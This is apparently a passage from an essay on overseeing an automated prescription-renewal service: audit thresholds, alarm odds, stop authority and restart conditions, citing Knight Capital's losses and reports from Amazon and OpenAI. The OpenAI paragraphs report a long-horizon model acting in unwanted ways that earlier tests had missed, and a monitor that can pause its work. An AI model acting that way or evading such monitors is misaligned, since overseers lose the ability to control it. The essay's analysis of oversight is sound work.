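| True error rate | Errors that auditors notice | Chance of an alarm each month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | All | 1% |
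| 0.5% | All | 60% |
| 0.5% | Half | 16% |

A false alarm would occur about once in eight years. After the rise to 0.5%, the service sends about 33 extra wrong renewals a month. If the auditors make no mistakes, the alarm takes 1.7 months on average, and by then the service has sent about 56 extra wrong renewals, causing $111,000 of harm. If the auditors miss half of the errors, the alarm takes more than six months on average, and the totals rise to about 210 extra wrong renewals and $420,000 of harm.

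Stopping at three errors would raise the monthly chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 79%, but false alarms would come about every 19 months. Doubling the audit and stopping at six errors would raise the chance to 84% without more false alarms. That would cost another $50,000 a year and prevent about $32,000 of harm each time the error rate jumped this way, so it would be worth the money only if such jumps were frequent. Helping weak auditors notice every error would prevent about $310,000 of harm per jump. The operator should therefore give auditors the hospital record and enough time before giving them more cases.

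A simple count also doesn't show whether the errors share a cause. Auditors normally find fewer than one error a month, so two with the same cause are suspicious. The operator can stop automatic renewals of that drug at the second matching error and leave the rest of the service running.

Audits are too slow for some faults. Knight lost its money before an audit could have started, and only an automatic cap could have helped. Other faults can be reported before an audit would find them. A pharmacist who phones to query an odd dose, for example, may be reporting the first of 900 cases. Such reports are useless, as Knight's 97 emails were, unless someone reads them and has the authority to act on them.

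### Who can stop the service, and on what evidence

Stopping the renewal service for a day would cost about $2,200 if pharmacists reviewed 274 requests at $5 each and waiting cost patients another $3 each. At $2,000 of harm per wrong renewal, a stop is worthwhile if it is likely to prevent at least two that day. Nobody should have to prove a fault before ordering a stop.

| Who | What they can do | Evidence they need |
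|---|---|---|
| Any pharmacist in the service or at a receiving pharmacy | Suspend automatic renewal of one drug for a day | A reasonable suspicion |
| The manager on duty | Stop all automatic renewals | A possible serious injury, signs of a wider fault, or a change that nobody certified |
| The audit system | Stop all automatic renewals without asking the manager | A fourth error in a month |
| The board that certified the service | Withdraw the permission | A confirmed fault, an overdue audit or an error rate above the certified limit |

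The manager should not be able to overrule the audit alarm, because the service saves money whenever it keeps running. The permission should also lapse when its certificate expires, unless someone decides to continue it.

All this assumes that pharmacists are available to take over. Handling 274 requests a day at five minutes each takes nearly 23 hours, enough work for three people. An operator that has dismissed its pharmacists can still switch the service off, but patients will run out of tablets, so everyone involved will have a strong reason to explain away the warning signs. Before asking for permission, an operator should subtract the cost of keeping trained people in reserve from the savings of automatic action.

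Taking the permission back can mean letting the system keep making proposals but again requiring a person to review them before they take effect. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that, after a series of outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI's help. Amazon disputed the report, telling Fortune (2026) that it required no such approval, that only one of the incidents under discussion was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. Whichever account is right, adding a reviewer after a failure helps only if the reviewer would have caught the problem that caused it.

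### What must be true before the service restarts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff monitored access to a model built to work unaided for long periods, then paused that access when the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, still with monitoring.

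This is a sensible order of work, and the small initial release made it possible to stop early. But OpenAI itself built the model, decided what counted as low severity and approved the restart. In July 2026 it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart, a period of only several weeks. Replaying known failures is also a favourable test of the fix, because the developer designed it with those failures in mind.

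Knight's history shows the danger of fixing only the last failure. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, as one of them did ten months later.

Before the renewal service restarts, its operator should be able to explain the fault and why the tests and audits missed it. Staff should also have identified and contacted every patient who may have received a wrong renewal. If they cannot identify these patients, they may have to recheck the whole month's renewals. At an error rate of 0.5%, rechecking 8,333 renewals would cost about $42,000 and find about 42 errors, which is worthwhile if at least half of the harm can still be prevented.

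The corrected version should then pass the cases that went wrong, plus new ones that outside pharmacists write to find similar faults in other drugs. After that, it should return to prior review, and the count of error-free renewals goes back to zero. At 274 renewals a day, reaching 1,200 again takes less than five days and costs $6,000. The board that certified the service should decide on the restart, which should cover one group of drugs at a time, with a lower daily cap at first.

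An audit alarm may also result from chance, with four unrelated errors and no sign of a fault. The same 1,200 checks would help show that, and the service could resume within a week. If errors keep appearing and nobody can find the cause, the service should keep proposing renewals for pharmacists to approve but send none by itself.
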